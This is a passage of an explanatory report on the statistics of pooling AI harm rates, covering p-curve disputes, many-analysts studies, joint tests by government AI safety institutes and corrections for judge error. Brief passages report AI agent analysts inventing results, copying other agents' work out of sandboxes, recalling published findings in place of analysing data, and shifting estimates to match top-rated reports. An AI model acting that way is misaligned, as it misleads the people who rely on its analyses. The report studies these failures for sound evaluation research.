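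The original test for right skew divides each p-value by 0.05, takes the natural logarithms, adds them up and multiplies the total by −2. If there is no effect, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per study. For p-values of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.04, the result is 14.71 on 6 degrees of freedom. The probability of a result at least that high is 0.023, so these three p-values are unlikely to come from selective reporting alone.

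P-curve usually doesn't work for a plain harm rate, because there is no useful hypothesis to test. A single harmful response disproves the obvious one, that the true rate is zero. An analyst could test whether a model's rate is below some limit, such as 5%, if the researchers had set that limit in advance and chose which results to publish by whether the model met it. If teams instead publish the rates that are close to 20%, they aren't selecting for significance, so p-curve can't detect the selection.

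Safety papers often report comparisons as percentages without p-values, so the analyst has to calculate the p-values from the counts. Researchers usually run the same prompts with and without the safeguard, which calls for a paired test. P-curve also needs independent results, so ten safeguards compared with the same baseline responses don't count as ten separate studies. BITSS's *P-Curve*, a teaching page on research transparency, notes that the method doesn't technically apply to discrete statistics. Counts of harmful responses are discrete, so only certain p-values are possible and the curve may not be flat even when there is no effect, a problem that matters most for small tests and rare harms.

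### The dispute over p-curve

Critics have questioned both how to interpret the p-curve's shape and how the tests measure it. Erdfelder and Heck (2019), in *Detecting Evidential Value and p-Hacking With the p-Curve Tool*, point out that the curve can be right-skewed even when there is no effect. For example, suppose researchers in each study run ten independent analyses of a useless safeguard and report only the lowest p-value. About 24% of the significant results will be below 0.01 and 17% between 0.04 and 0.05. In a large enough collection of studies, this slight right skew would look like evidence that the safeguard works.

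Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) make a more fundamental criticism in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*. They concentrate on a 2015 version of the test, which combines the p-values differently and gives great weight to any that are close to 0.05. In one of their examples, three studies have z-scores (distances from zero in standard errors) of 4, 3.4 and 1.964. The test gives a p-value of 0.048, so the set counts as having evidential value. Rounding the last score to 1.96 raises the p-value to 0.198, and the set no longer counts as having it.

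Morey and Davis-Stober also show that stronger evidence from one study can make the overall result weaker. A study with a p-value of 0.051 is left out, but at 0.049 it would count heavily against the rest. Even when the test works as intended, a significant result shows only that at least one study in the set found a real effect. People often take it as evidence that the whole set is of good quality. In papers that cited the 2015 version, 84% of the p-curve analyses found evidential value. Morey and Davis-Stober recommend against using the tests in their current form.

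*P-curve works in practice* (Simonsohn, 2025) accepts that p-curve can behave in these ways but argues that it rarely matters. In simulations with about ten significant studies each, Simonsohn lowered every p-value slightly, and the overall result became weaker in at most 2.8% of cases. Adding a study with a p-value of 0.04988 reduced the test's power by no more than 5 percentage points, and such a study is very rare. The p-curve software also shows how the result changes without the most extreme studies, which would reveal the problem in the rounding example.

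Simonsohn also defends the 2015 method for being less affected by a single very strong result. If one study has a p-value of 0.000001 and four others have 0.045, the original method gives clear evidence (p = 0.012) and the 2015 method gives none (p = 0.68). A coding error or fraud could produce one extreme result, so it makes sense to trust several moderately strong ones more. This seems to be an advantage for safety tests, because a bug in one team's judge could easily create an enormous effect.

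The two sides are partly answering different questions, since Morey and Davis-Stober ask whether the tests follow sound principles and Simonsohn asks how often they mislead people. Choosing between them is unlikely to change the conclusion for a set of safeguard studies with mostly very low p-values, but the rounding example is a good reason not to rely on the test when the set is borderline.

The case against p-curve's estimate of average power is stronger. Morey and Davis-Stober give an example in which the true average is 66% but the estimate approaches 87%, and adding more studies doesn't correct it. Simonsohn replies that the estimate is accurate in most realistic simulations, and attributes the bias to a few studies with extremely high power. But Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) reports that p-curve predicted a 91% success rate for a large psychology replication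 project in which only 36% of replications succeeded. Replication Index is a blog by one of the developers of z-curve, the rival method it recommends. Erik (2026), in *Concerns about the z-curve method*, argues that z-curve has similar problems.

### Too many significant results

In 2007, Ioannidis and Trikalinos proposed a simpler test that, unlike p-curve, directly checks whether results are missing. The analyst calculates each study's power, adds the figures up to get the expected number of significant results, and checks whether the actual number is higher.

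If ten teams test a safeguard that lowers harm from 20% to 13%, and each has 47% power, four or five of them should get a significant result. If all ten report one, something is probably wrong, because that would happen by chance about once in 1,900 times. This is another form of excess agreement, in whether the results are significant rather than in the numbers themselves.

The true effect is unknown, so analysts usually estimate it from the published results. If teams publish only significant results, this estimate is too high, which makes the selection harder for the test to detect. In this example, the average published reduction is about 10 points, although the true reduction is 7. A reduction of 10 points would give each study 80% power, so ten significant results out of ten would have a probability of about 11%, which most analysts would not find suspicious.

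Differences between the studies are also a problem. If the safeguard works well on some kinds of harm and hardly at all on others, no single effect size gives the right power for every study. The test also can't identify which results are suspect, or whether researchers hid whole studies or just the analyses that failed. Like p-curve, it can't be used on plain harm rates, because there are no significant results to count.

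### Faults that leave no trace

The tools differ in which kinds of selection they can detect, but a fault common to all the studies escapes every one of them:

| What happened | Egger's test and trim-and-fill | P-curve | Excess-significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests with unwelcome results stay unpublished | May detect it with enough studies of different sizes | Can show whether this alone explains the significant results | May detect it if the estimated effect is not too inflated |
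| Teams publish only harm rates near an accepted figure | Miss it | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Small and large tests use different methods | May give a false alarm | Does not use study size | May use the wrong power |
| Every study uses a judge with the same bias | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

The shared judge from the earlier example adds five percentage points to every harm rate. This moves the whole funnel to the right without changing its shape, so trim-and-fill has no asymmetry to correct.

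In comparisons, a shared fault can even look like strong evidence. Suppose a safeguard makes a model begin every answer with an apology, and the judge is a keyword rule that counts any apology as a refusal. Every study will find a huge drop in harm, even if the model then gives the same dangerous instructions. The p-values will be tiny, the p-curve will have a strong right skew, and the excess-significance test will show no excess, since studies of an apparent effect this large should all be significant. Simonsohn and colleagues acknowledge that a set of studies can have evidential value because the studies are flawed, since p-curve tests only whether selective reporting could explain the results.

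## What happens when many teams answer the same question

Many-analysts studies let us see directly the hidden research choices that funnel plots and p-curves detect only by their traces. The organisers give independent teams the same question, and usually the same data, and compare their answers. An unlucky sample affects all the teams that share it in much the same way, so nearly all the spread between their answers comes from differences in method. These studies therefore measure how far apart reasonable differences in method should push results, which is the hardest thing to estimate for harm rates.

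### Three studies with human teams

In the best-known study, from 2018, 29 teams investigated whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports that 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. Compared with light-skinned players, dark-skinned players had slightly lower odds of a red card in the lowest estimate and nearly three times the odds in the highest.

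In a 2022 study, 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social policies, and they disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organisers tried to explain the spread in results using what they knew about the teams and their choices. Balaji and colleagues note that these factors accounted for only 2.6% of the variance and that 95.2% remained unexplained.

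A 2024 study in finance had 164 teams test the same six hypotheses about market quality. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) reports that the spread between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis. If the two are equal, one team's confidence interval reflects only half of the total variance. The 2024 study took 343 researchers and about 27 years of combined work, which helps explain why such studies are rare.

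### Did the teams answer the same question?

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the teams in the red-card study disagreed because the question was vague. One team might compare all dark-skinned players with all light-skinned ones, while another compares only players in the same position and league. Both could be right, because they are estimating different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about attack success rates.

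Studies that use AI agents as the analysts can test this reply, because agents are cheap enough to run thousands of times. Bertran and colleagues gave agents three datasets, including the red-card data, and fixed the estimand for each. The estimand for the red-card data was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players. The agents, which ran on four language models, made all the other decisions. A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected those with faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

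The results still varied widely. One question was whether ideology and policy views are more closely linked in people who watch more television news. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among the runs that passed the audit.

This shows that naming an estimand isn't enough, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An "adjusted" difference depends on what the analyst adjusts for, and the agents could choose that. In a further test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates then clustered around the human team's result. A detailed enough specification can remove most of the spread, but the agents are then mostly repeating one team's analysis, and their agreement is little evidence that the analysis was right.

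### What the analysts expect to find

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. They told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false in the most sceptical version, and to find whatever analysis gave it the strongest support in the most partisan one. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most partisan version than with the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs under the two sets of instructions that asked for confirmation, compared with 21 to 23% under the other three. These rejections reduced the effect of the instructions but didn't remove it.

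Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made little difference. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a much larger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, where they gave agents opposite opinions on four questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, the average estimates of the two camps of agents differed by 0.020, which was 72% of the 0.028 difference between human teams with opposite views. The two camps of agents still differed by 0.008 when the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship.

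The two studies probably differ because of how much the agents could search. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models in ten rounds, look at the results after each round, and report one model at the end. In the first round the two camps got nearly the same results. The gap grew as agents decided what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. It remained when the researchers fixed the target quantity in advance, which is further evidence that a vague question doesn't fully explain it.

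Reviewers could not easily spot the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 final analyses. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human experts passed 78%, although the experts agreed only weakly with one another. On the immigration question, the range covering 95% of the acceptable analyses was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

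Miao and colleagues then compared the human teams' results with 4,392 acceptable analyses by agents. They found that 40% of the human teams' statistically significant results were as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' results, compared with 17% of the agents' own significant results. They interpret this as a sign of selective reporting by the human teams. That may be right, but about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some of the extreme results may come from different methods.

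Teams that expect different harm rates would tend to get results that are further apart as they adjust their prompts and judges. If every team has read that a model's harm rate is 20%, the same kind of adjustment would bring their results closer together. Some of the agents in Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs reached agreement without analysing the dataset at all, by recalling the published red-card findings from their training data.

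### How 150 agents came to agree

In Gao and Xiao's experiment, agreement formed step by step. They gave 150 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude models, every trade and price quote from 2015 to 2024 for a large American share fund. Each agent had to estimate the yearly percentage change in six quantities, such as trading volume. The agents worked in sealed environments because, in trial runs without them, some had found and copied others' work.

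The table shows how much the agents disagreed when they worked alone. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points per year. The third column lists the choice that explained the most variance.

| Quantity | Interquartile range, all agents | Most important choice | Share of variance explained | Interquartile range among agents who made the same choice |
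|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% | 1.45 to 2.73 |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% | 0.003 to 0.11 |
| Realized spread | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% | 1.26 to 3.26 |
| Volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% | 0.005 to 0.12 |
| Price impact | 10.34 | Type of measure | 62% | 1.35 to 2.59 |

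(The last figure for price impact leaves out one group of six agents, whose range was 6.98.)

The vagueness of the question explains almost all of the disagreement about volume. Agents that measured volume in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both can be true, since the fund's share price rose over the decade. For market efficiency and the realized spread, no single choice explained even a fifth of the variance, so a clearer question would have helped less.

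Next, two AI reviewers criticised and rated each report, and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the interquartile range changed by less than 11% for each of the six quantities. Across all six, 28% of the estimates moved towards the middle of the group and 36% moved away from it.

Finally, each agent read the five highest-rated reports and revised its own again. Among agents that ended up with the same kind of measure, the interquartile range now fell by 80 to 99%. The range across all agents rose for some quantities and fell for others, because different groups settled on different measures. A reader who saw only one group's final reports would find dozens of analysts in almost perfect agreement.

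Gao and Xiao conclude that most of this was imitation. Their best evidence comes from volume, where 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In the first round, 60 of the 150 agents had used shares. If the other 90 used dollars, switching at these rates would leave about 98 with shares and 52 with dollars. The agents would still disagree, but most would have changed sides, and it is hard to see what argument could have persuaded both groups to switch.

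The evidence on market efficiency is less clear. 71% of the agents that had used one common measure switched to the measure used in the top-rated reports. They may have switched because they learned that this measure is better. But seeing which reports scored highest brought the agents together, after written reviews meant to give them reasons for changing had failed to do so.

The agents added no data between the second and third rounds, so if most of the final reports in a group follow one of five examples, they provide about as much evidence as those five. The formula for the effective number of evaluations gives the same answer when the correlation between results is close to 1. Published safety benchmarks may well have the same effect as the top-rated reports if teams adopt a well-known benchmark's judge because everyone else uses it.

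Agents can also agree without copying, because they have the same habits. Gao and Xiao repeated the first round with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, and 34 of them counted volume in shares. Their interquartile range for volume was only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Anyone who had run only the OpenAI agents would have thought the question had a clear answer. Similarly, all 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line through the whole period, while 58% of the human teams in the earlier finance study had used a method based on relative changes that no agent tried. (The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged trend lines.)

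Some of the agreement was more convincing. In both companies' groups of agents, the typical estimate was that the quoted spread fell 6.2% a year. For volatility, the typical estimate was a rise of 2.9% in one group and 3.1% in the other. Shared habits are a weaker explanation for this agreement because the agents came from different developers and had not seen one another's work, though they all had the same data and instructions.

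### When safety institutes test the same model

The nearest equivalents in AI safety are three exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The first is the most useful here because the American, British and Singaporean institutes separately ran the same tests on one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The network reported the results in November 2024 in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The tests measured ability rather than harm, but the reasons the institutes' results differed would also apply to harm rates.

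On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US had used the same examples. The institutes shared their code and the model's responses, and found that they had set different limits on response length and extracted the final answers differently. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's result was 96.2%.

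Singapore's figure moved towards the others because somebody found a fault in the procedure, whereas Gao and Xiao's agents moved after seeing what scored well. The report gives both the old and the new figure, so readers can see what changed. But the institutes looked for a fault because their results differed. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would presumably have agreed on a figure near 90% and had no reason to investigate.

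The institutes did not reconcile their scores on a reading comprehension test, which were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US. The American team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompts. The other two gave basic instructions, and Singapore also included four examples. None of these scores is wrong. The American score is closer to the best the model can do, and the British score is closer to what it does with little help. A harm rate also depends on how hard the tester tries to provoke harm, so the estimand should specify that effort.

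The later exercises included more institutes but produced fewer independent results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces what each of the ten member institutes did. In all three exercises, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In the second, which covered ten languages, Singapore ran all the multilingual tests on its own platform and wrote the guide that the other institutes used to label the responses. Although the report lists many countries, this part of the exercise was closer to one evaluation with many annotators than to ten evaluations. Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the third.

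*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on that third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore again ran the main tests on fraud and leaks of private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Depending on the language, agents handled about 33 to 57% of tasks safely with one model and 14 to 35% with the other.

With 156 tasks, the standard error is about 4 points for the first model and 3.4 for the second. Chance alone would give nine results ranges of about 12 and 10 points respectively, so the actual ranges are roughly twice as wide. The excess can't be attributed to language alone, because each institute labelled its own languages, and Seah and colleagues say that some annotators were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to judge. Translations also varied in quality. A low result in one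 language could reflect the model, the translator or the annotator, and the design cannot separate them.

The counting rule also made the pass rates harder to interpret. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused to do it or, in some cases, if it couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. A pass rate of 46% therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved harmfully in the other 54% of cases. The UK AI Security Institute calls the findings indicative and notes that the dataset was small.

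The cybersecurity part of the exercise was better designed to explain differences. The British, Australian and EU teams began with the same settings for two models on two sets of hacking challenges, then changed one setting at a time. They fitted a statistical model to all the results together and found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no clear effect, and a higher temperature (more randomness in the model's responses) lowered performance for only one of the two models. These tests also measured ability, so wording may matter more for harm rates, as it did in Zhang's study of judges.

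Other joint tests are less informative about agreement. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published results for the same Anthropic model, but they had run "separate but complementary tests", as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models using their own in-house tests. Such arrangements can reveal problems that a developer has missed, but they can't show how much two evaluators' estimates of the same harm rate would differ, because the evaluators didn't set out to measure the same rate.

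### A many-evaluators study of one harm rate

Nobody seems to have run a many-analysts study of a harm rate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison of five benchmarks came close, but those benchmarks were already public and not fully independent. A better study would recruit perhaps twelve teams and have each build a complete evaluation without seeing the others' work.

All the teams should test the same fixed version of one model. An open model is safest, since nobody can update it halfway through. The organisers could also retrain it slightly in private, so that teams have no published figure to remember or aim at. Bertran and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the original study's hypothesis for one of their datasets.

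The estimand should be in writing. It might be the share of requests for help with consumer fraud, phrased in English as ordinary people would phrase them, to which the model gives at least one step that makes the fraud easier, on a single try at its default settings. This rules out some causes of disagreement, such as counting any success in ten tries. It leaves three things for the teams to decide:

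- the prompts that represent such requests
- the judge, including its instructions and cut-off
- the remaining counting rules, such as what to do with unclear verdicts and technical failures

Even a small decision about which tasks to count can change the result. If a model passes 60 of 156 tasks and 16 are impossible to judge, its pass rate is 38% with those 16 in the total and 43% without them.

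Each team would hand in its prompts, judge and counting rule before seeing any results from the final model. The organisers would then run everyone's prompts, store the responses, and have every judge score all of them. Twelve teams with 300 prompts each, and five responses to each prompt, would produce 18,000 responses and 216,000 verdicts. The twelve sets of prompts, twelve judges and twelve counting rules can be combined in 1,728 ways, and each combination gives a harm rate.

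This swapping is the main advantage over the human studies. Their organisers had to list the teams' choices afterwards and look for correlations, which explained very little in the study of 73 teams. Such lists are often incomplete. Balaji and colleagues report that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' agents did not fit the categories prepared. With swapping, organisers can measure a strict judge's effect by having it assess every team's responses, without knowing why it is strict.

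If the teams' choices are unrelated to one another, the variance of the harm rate that a single team would publish is

σ²(prompts) + σ²(judges) + σ²(counting) + σ²(interactions) + s².

Each σ² is the variance from one kind of choice, and s² is the sampling variance. Interactions are effects that depend on a particular combination of choices, such as a judge that scores strictly only on one team's kind of prompt. Miao and colleagues similarly divide uncertainty into a part from the data and a part from the analysis.

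Suppose the standard deviations were 6 points for prompts, 8 for judges, 3 for counting rules, 4 for interactions and 2.3 for sampling. Their squares add up to about 130, so single-team results would have a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Judges would cause about half of the variance and sampling only 4% of it. If every team used the same judge, the standard deviation would fall to about 8 points, but only by hiding that judge's bias.

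The same data would provide a direct test for excess agreement. The next table is an invented example with four teams and one counting rule. Each row is a team's set of prompts and each column is a team's judge:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts A | **20%** | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Prompts B | 26% | **19%** | 16% | 11% |
| Prompts C | 31% | 24% | **21%** | 16% |
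| Prompts D | 35% | 28% | 25% | **20%** |

The figures in bold are what the teams would have published, each using its own prompts and its own judge. They range from 19 to 21% and seem to strongly confirm one another. The rest of the table shows that the methods differ enormously. Team A wrote mild prompts and built a strict judge, while team D did the reverse. The four bold figures have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, whereas pairing prompts and judges at random would typically give about 9.

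There are 24 ways to give each set of prompts a different judge, and the teams' own pairing produces the closest agreement. That would happen by chance about 4% of the time. With six teams there are 720 pairings, so the test could give much stronger evidence. Close agreement of this kind would suggest that the teams had adjusted their judges until the harm rate looked right. It could also have an innocent cause, such as a tendency for people who write mild prompts to have a stricter idea of harm.

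The number of teams limits how precisely a study can measure the spread in their answers. An estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 32% with six teams and about 21% with twelve. The organisers could also test the reply that the spread comes from a vague question by giving a second group of twelve teams only a loose question, such as how often the model helps with fraud. Giving the first group a written estimand would have to cut the standard deviation almost in half before the organisers could clearly distinguish the difference from chance.

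AI agents could fill some of the places cheaply, since Gao and Xiao's whole experiment cost $1,558. But agents that run on the same model tend to make similar choices, so twelve copies of one agent wouldn't be as independent as twelve teams. It would be better to use agents from several developers alongside people, and to report the spread of the agents' results separately.

Once the first results are on record, the teams should compare their work in stages. They could first exchange code and responses, but not harm rates, and correct any fault that another team can reproduce. They would then see one another's rates, and any later change would count as a separate result. The institutes' first report similarly recommends registering plans in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. With the original, corrected and final figures, readers could see how much of the final agreement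 came from fixing mistakes and how much appeared only after the teams knew what the others had found.

Swapping judges can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. To find one, the organisers would need people outside the teams to label a random sample of the stored responses without seeing the judges' verdicts. Seah and colleagues kept judges' verdicts off their annotators' main worksheet for this reason, after feedback from the previous exercise. The sample should include responses that every judge called harmless, because any harmful response that all twelve judges missed would be among them.

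## How to pool harm rates soundly

Few analysts can commission twelve coordinated evaluations, so most must pool existing ones. They should calculate the average after they have decided what it should represent and which evaluations to include, estimated how often the judges were wrong, and identified what the evaluations share.

Official guidance covers only part of this work. In July 2026, the network of government institutes behind the joint tests, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guide advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and to check automatic scoring against human judgments, but it leaves out red teaming, tests of how models tend to behave, and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*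 introduces draft guidance from the US standards agency that covers analysis and reporting, but only for automated benchmarks.

### Write the estimand and sort the evaluations

The first step is to write down the estimand, because every later choice depends on it. It should specify the model version, the kind of request, the definition of harm, the number of tries, and whether the rate describes only the test prompts or all requests of that kind. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 work on evaluation statistics, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy, and explains that they need different error bars.

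Suppose a test has 200 prompts. Half of them never produce harm, and the other half produce it 40% of the time, so the harm rate is 20%. The table shows the standard error for each estimand:

| Runs per prompt | These 200 prompts only | All requests of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Repeating the prompts averages out the model's randomness but doesn't show how the model would respond to others. Even with endless repetition, the error in the last column would still be 1.4 points. A pooled harm rate is usually meant to apply beyond the tested prompts, so it should be reported with the larger error.

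The next step is to exclude evaluations that estimate a different quantity, or to group them separately. Results from adversarial attacks should not be averaged with results from ordinary requests, nor rates of at least one success in ten tries with single-try rates. Someone who hasn't seen the harm rates should make these decisions from the descriptions of the methods, because a person who has seen the rates can too easily find a methodological objection to whichever result looks odd.

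### Get the individual verdicts

The analyst needs the verdict on every response, with identifiers for the prompt, the judge and the run. With only percentages, the analyst can't tell whether two tests share prompts and can't rescore the results.

Even simple counts are often missing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined nine published documents and found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. It proposes a minimum template for reporting tests that found no harm, most of which would suit any harm rate. Evaluators would state the kind of harm, the procedure, the number of trials and harmful outcomes, and the number of responses per prompt. They would also give an effective sample size,

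n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of responses, m is the number per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. With 100 prompts, five responses to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 responses are worth about 167 independent ones.

If a developer won't release individual verdicts, the counts are still enough to calculate a standard error. An evaluation that gives only a percentage, with no sample size, belongs in a separate table.

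### Correct for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the analyst can estimate the true harm rate a with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

a = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the true positive rate from earlier. Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes, or one minus the false positive rate. The correction has to come before pooling because it can change how well the results agree. In an earlier example, two evaluations both reported 20%. One judge had a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.88, so the corrected rate is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The other had 0.65 and 0.95, which gives 0.15/0.60, or 25%.

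The correction matters most when the observed rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. That judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a rate of 20% unchanged.

The denominator of the formula is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags responses at random. When J is small, a slight mistake in the estimated error rates has a huge effect. In the next table, the true harm rate is 10% for both judges. The good judge has the 0.92 and 0.88 from the example above, and the poor one has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50:

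| Estimated specificity | Corrected rate, good judge (J = 0.80) | Corrected rate, poor judge (J = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points too low | 7.7% | −12.5% |
| Exactly right | 10% | 10% |
| 2 points too high | 12.2% | 25% |

Analysts have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the confidence interval. In terms of harm rates, their approximate variance for the corrected rate is

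[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + a² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / J².

Here p is the observed rate among n test cases, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of responses that people labelled harmless and harmful. With 200 test cases and 100 labels of each kind, the good judge's corrected rate of 10% has a standard error of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the uncorrected 20%. The poor judge's corrected rate has a standard error of about 57 points, which makes it useless.

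For the good judge, uncertainty about specificity contributes over 100 times as much to this variance as uncertainty about sensitivity, because most responses are harmless. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample and then collecting more labels of whichever kind reduces the uncertainty most.

The software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items and applies the same minimum to human labels. Fifteen labels would be far too few here, because a specificity of 88% estimated from 15 harmless responses has a standard error of more than 8 percentage points.

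Analysts need fewer labels if they use one set of error rates for several models, but this is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's J was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. In one comparison, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the wrong model ahead with high confidence. In some of Fiedler's simulations, sharing error rates gave worse results than no correction.

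An alternative, PPI++, estimates the harm rate from human labels and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. Suppose people find 18% of a random sample harmful, while the judge flags 22% of that sample and 20% of all responses. The judge's figures suggest that the sample was slightly more harmful than the whole set, so the simplest version of the estimate is 18 + (20 − 22), or 16%. PPI++ gives this adjustment less weight when the judge predicts the human labels poorly.

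Fiedler found PPI++ more stable with poor judges, but it needs labels for each model. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it stays accurate even when the share of harmful responses differs between the labelled set and the test, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. The choice matters less if people label a random sample from each evaluation, since the labelled responses then resemble the test. If J is low for every evaluation, improving the judge would help more than changing the formula.

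Both methods correct towards the human labellers' standard, which varies too. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. Raters differed on about 85% of the responses, and men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Any difference on a five-point scale counted as disagreement, so people would agree more often on a yes-or-no question. But a pooled harm rate should come with a description of who labelled the responses and what instructions they had.

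### The correction in a medical red-teaming study

The medical red-teaming study mentioned earlier, *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025), shows the correction in use. It tested 15 models for four kinds of failure, and a sixteenth model for one of them. For three kinds, AI agents rewrote medical questions to make models change correct answers, disguised requests that would break privacy rules, and added details that might bias a recommendation. For the fourth, medical falsehoods, the models answered 131 fixed prompts, and a group of AI agents checked the answers.

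Pan and colleagues applied the Rogan-Gladen formula only to the medical falsehoods, where the judge was weakest. The judge had a sensitivity of 83.2%, and its other reported scores imply a specificity of about 80%. The paper gives average rates of 62.6% for nine proprietary models and 72.5% for six open ones, or 66.6% overall. Correcting 66.6% for the judge's errors gives 74%, which matches the paper's headline figure, so the correction seems to have raised the rate by about seven points.

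That increase depends on whether the judge was as accurate in the main test as in its validation. The harmless examples in the validation set were near-ideal answers vetted by physicians, which are probably easier to pass than a typical model's answer to a tricky prompt. If the specificity in the main test was 70%, the corrected rate would be 69%. The study also seems to have used the same error rates for every model, which Fiedler warns against.

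For each kind of failure, Pan and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the models' rates differed by more than chance would explain. The rates clearly differed for privacy, bias, medical falsehoods and changed answers to exam questions. The exception was the result cited earlier, in which the six best models' rates on open-ended health questions did not differ significantly (chi-squared = 4.90, 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.43).

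All six models faced the same 192 cases, but this test assumes independent ones. If some cases were hard for every model, the verdicts were correlated and the expected chi-squared was below 5. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be 2.5, and the p-value for the observed 4.90 would fall to about 0.08. The rates are therefore weaker evidence of similarity than the published p-value suggests. A test for matched responses would have avoided the problem. (For the exam questions, Pan and colleagues sampled separately from those each model had answered correctly, so those models did not all get the same questions.)

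The four kinds of failure are also a good example of results to keep separate. A changed exam answer and a leaked medical record are different harms, and averaging their rates would not estimate how often either occurs.

### Model what the evaluations share

Once the rates are corrected, the next step is to account for shared prompts, judges and models. A multilevel model does this by giving each source of variation its own effect:

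log-odds of harm = overall level + model + prompt set + prompt + judge.

Modeling harm rates in log-odds keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%. A prompt set's effect is how much more or less harm its prompts produce than average, and a judge's effect is how strict it is. The analyst usually assumes each kind of effect follows a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation. If a prompt appears in two evaluations, it has the same effect in both, so the model doesn't treat the two results as independent. An extra term can allow for a judge that is strict only about certain prompts.

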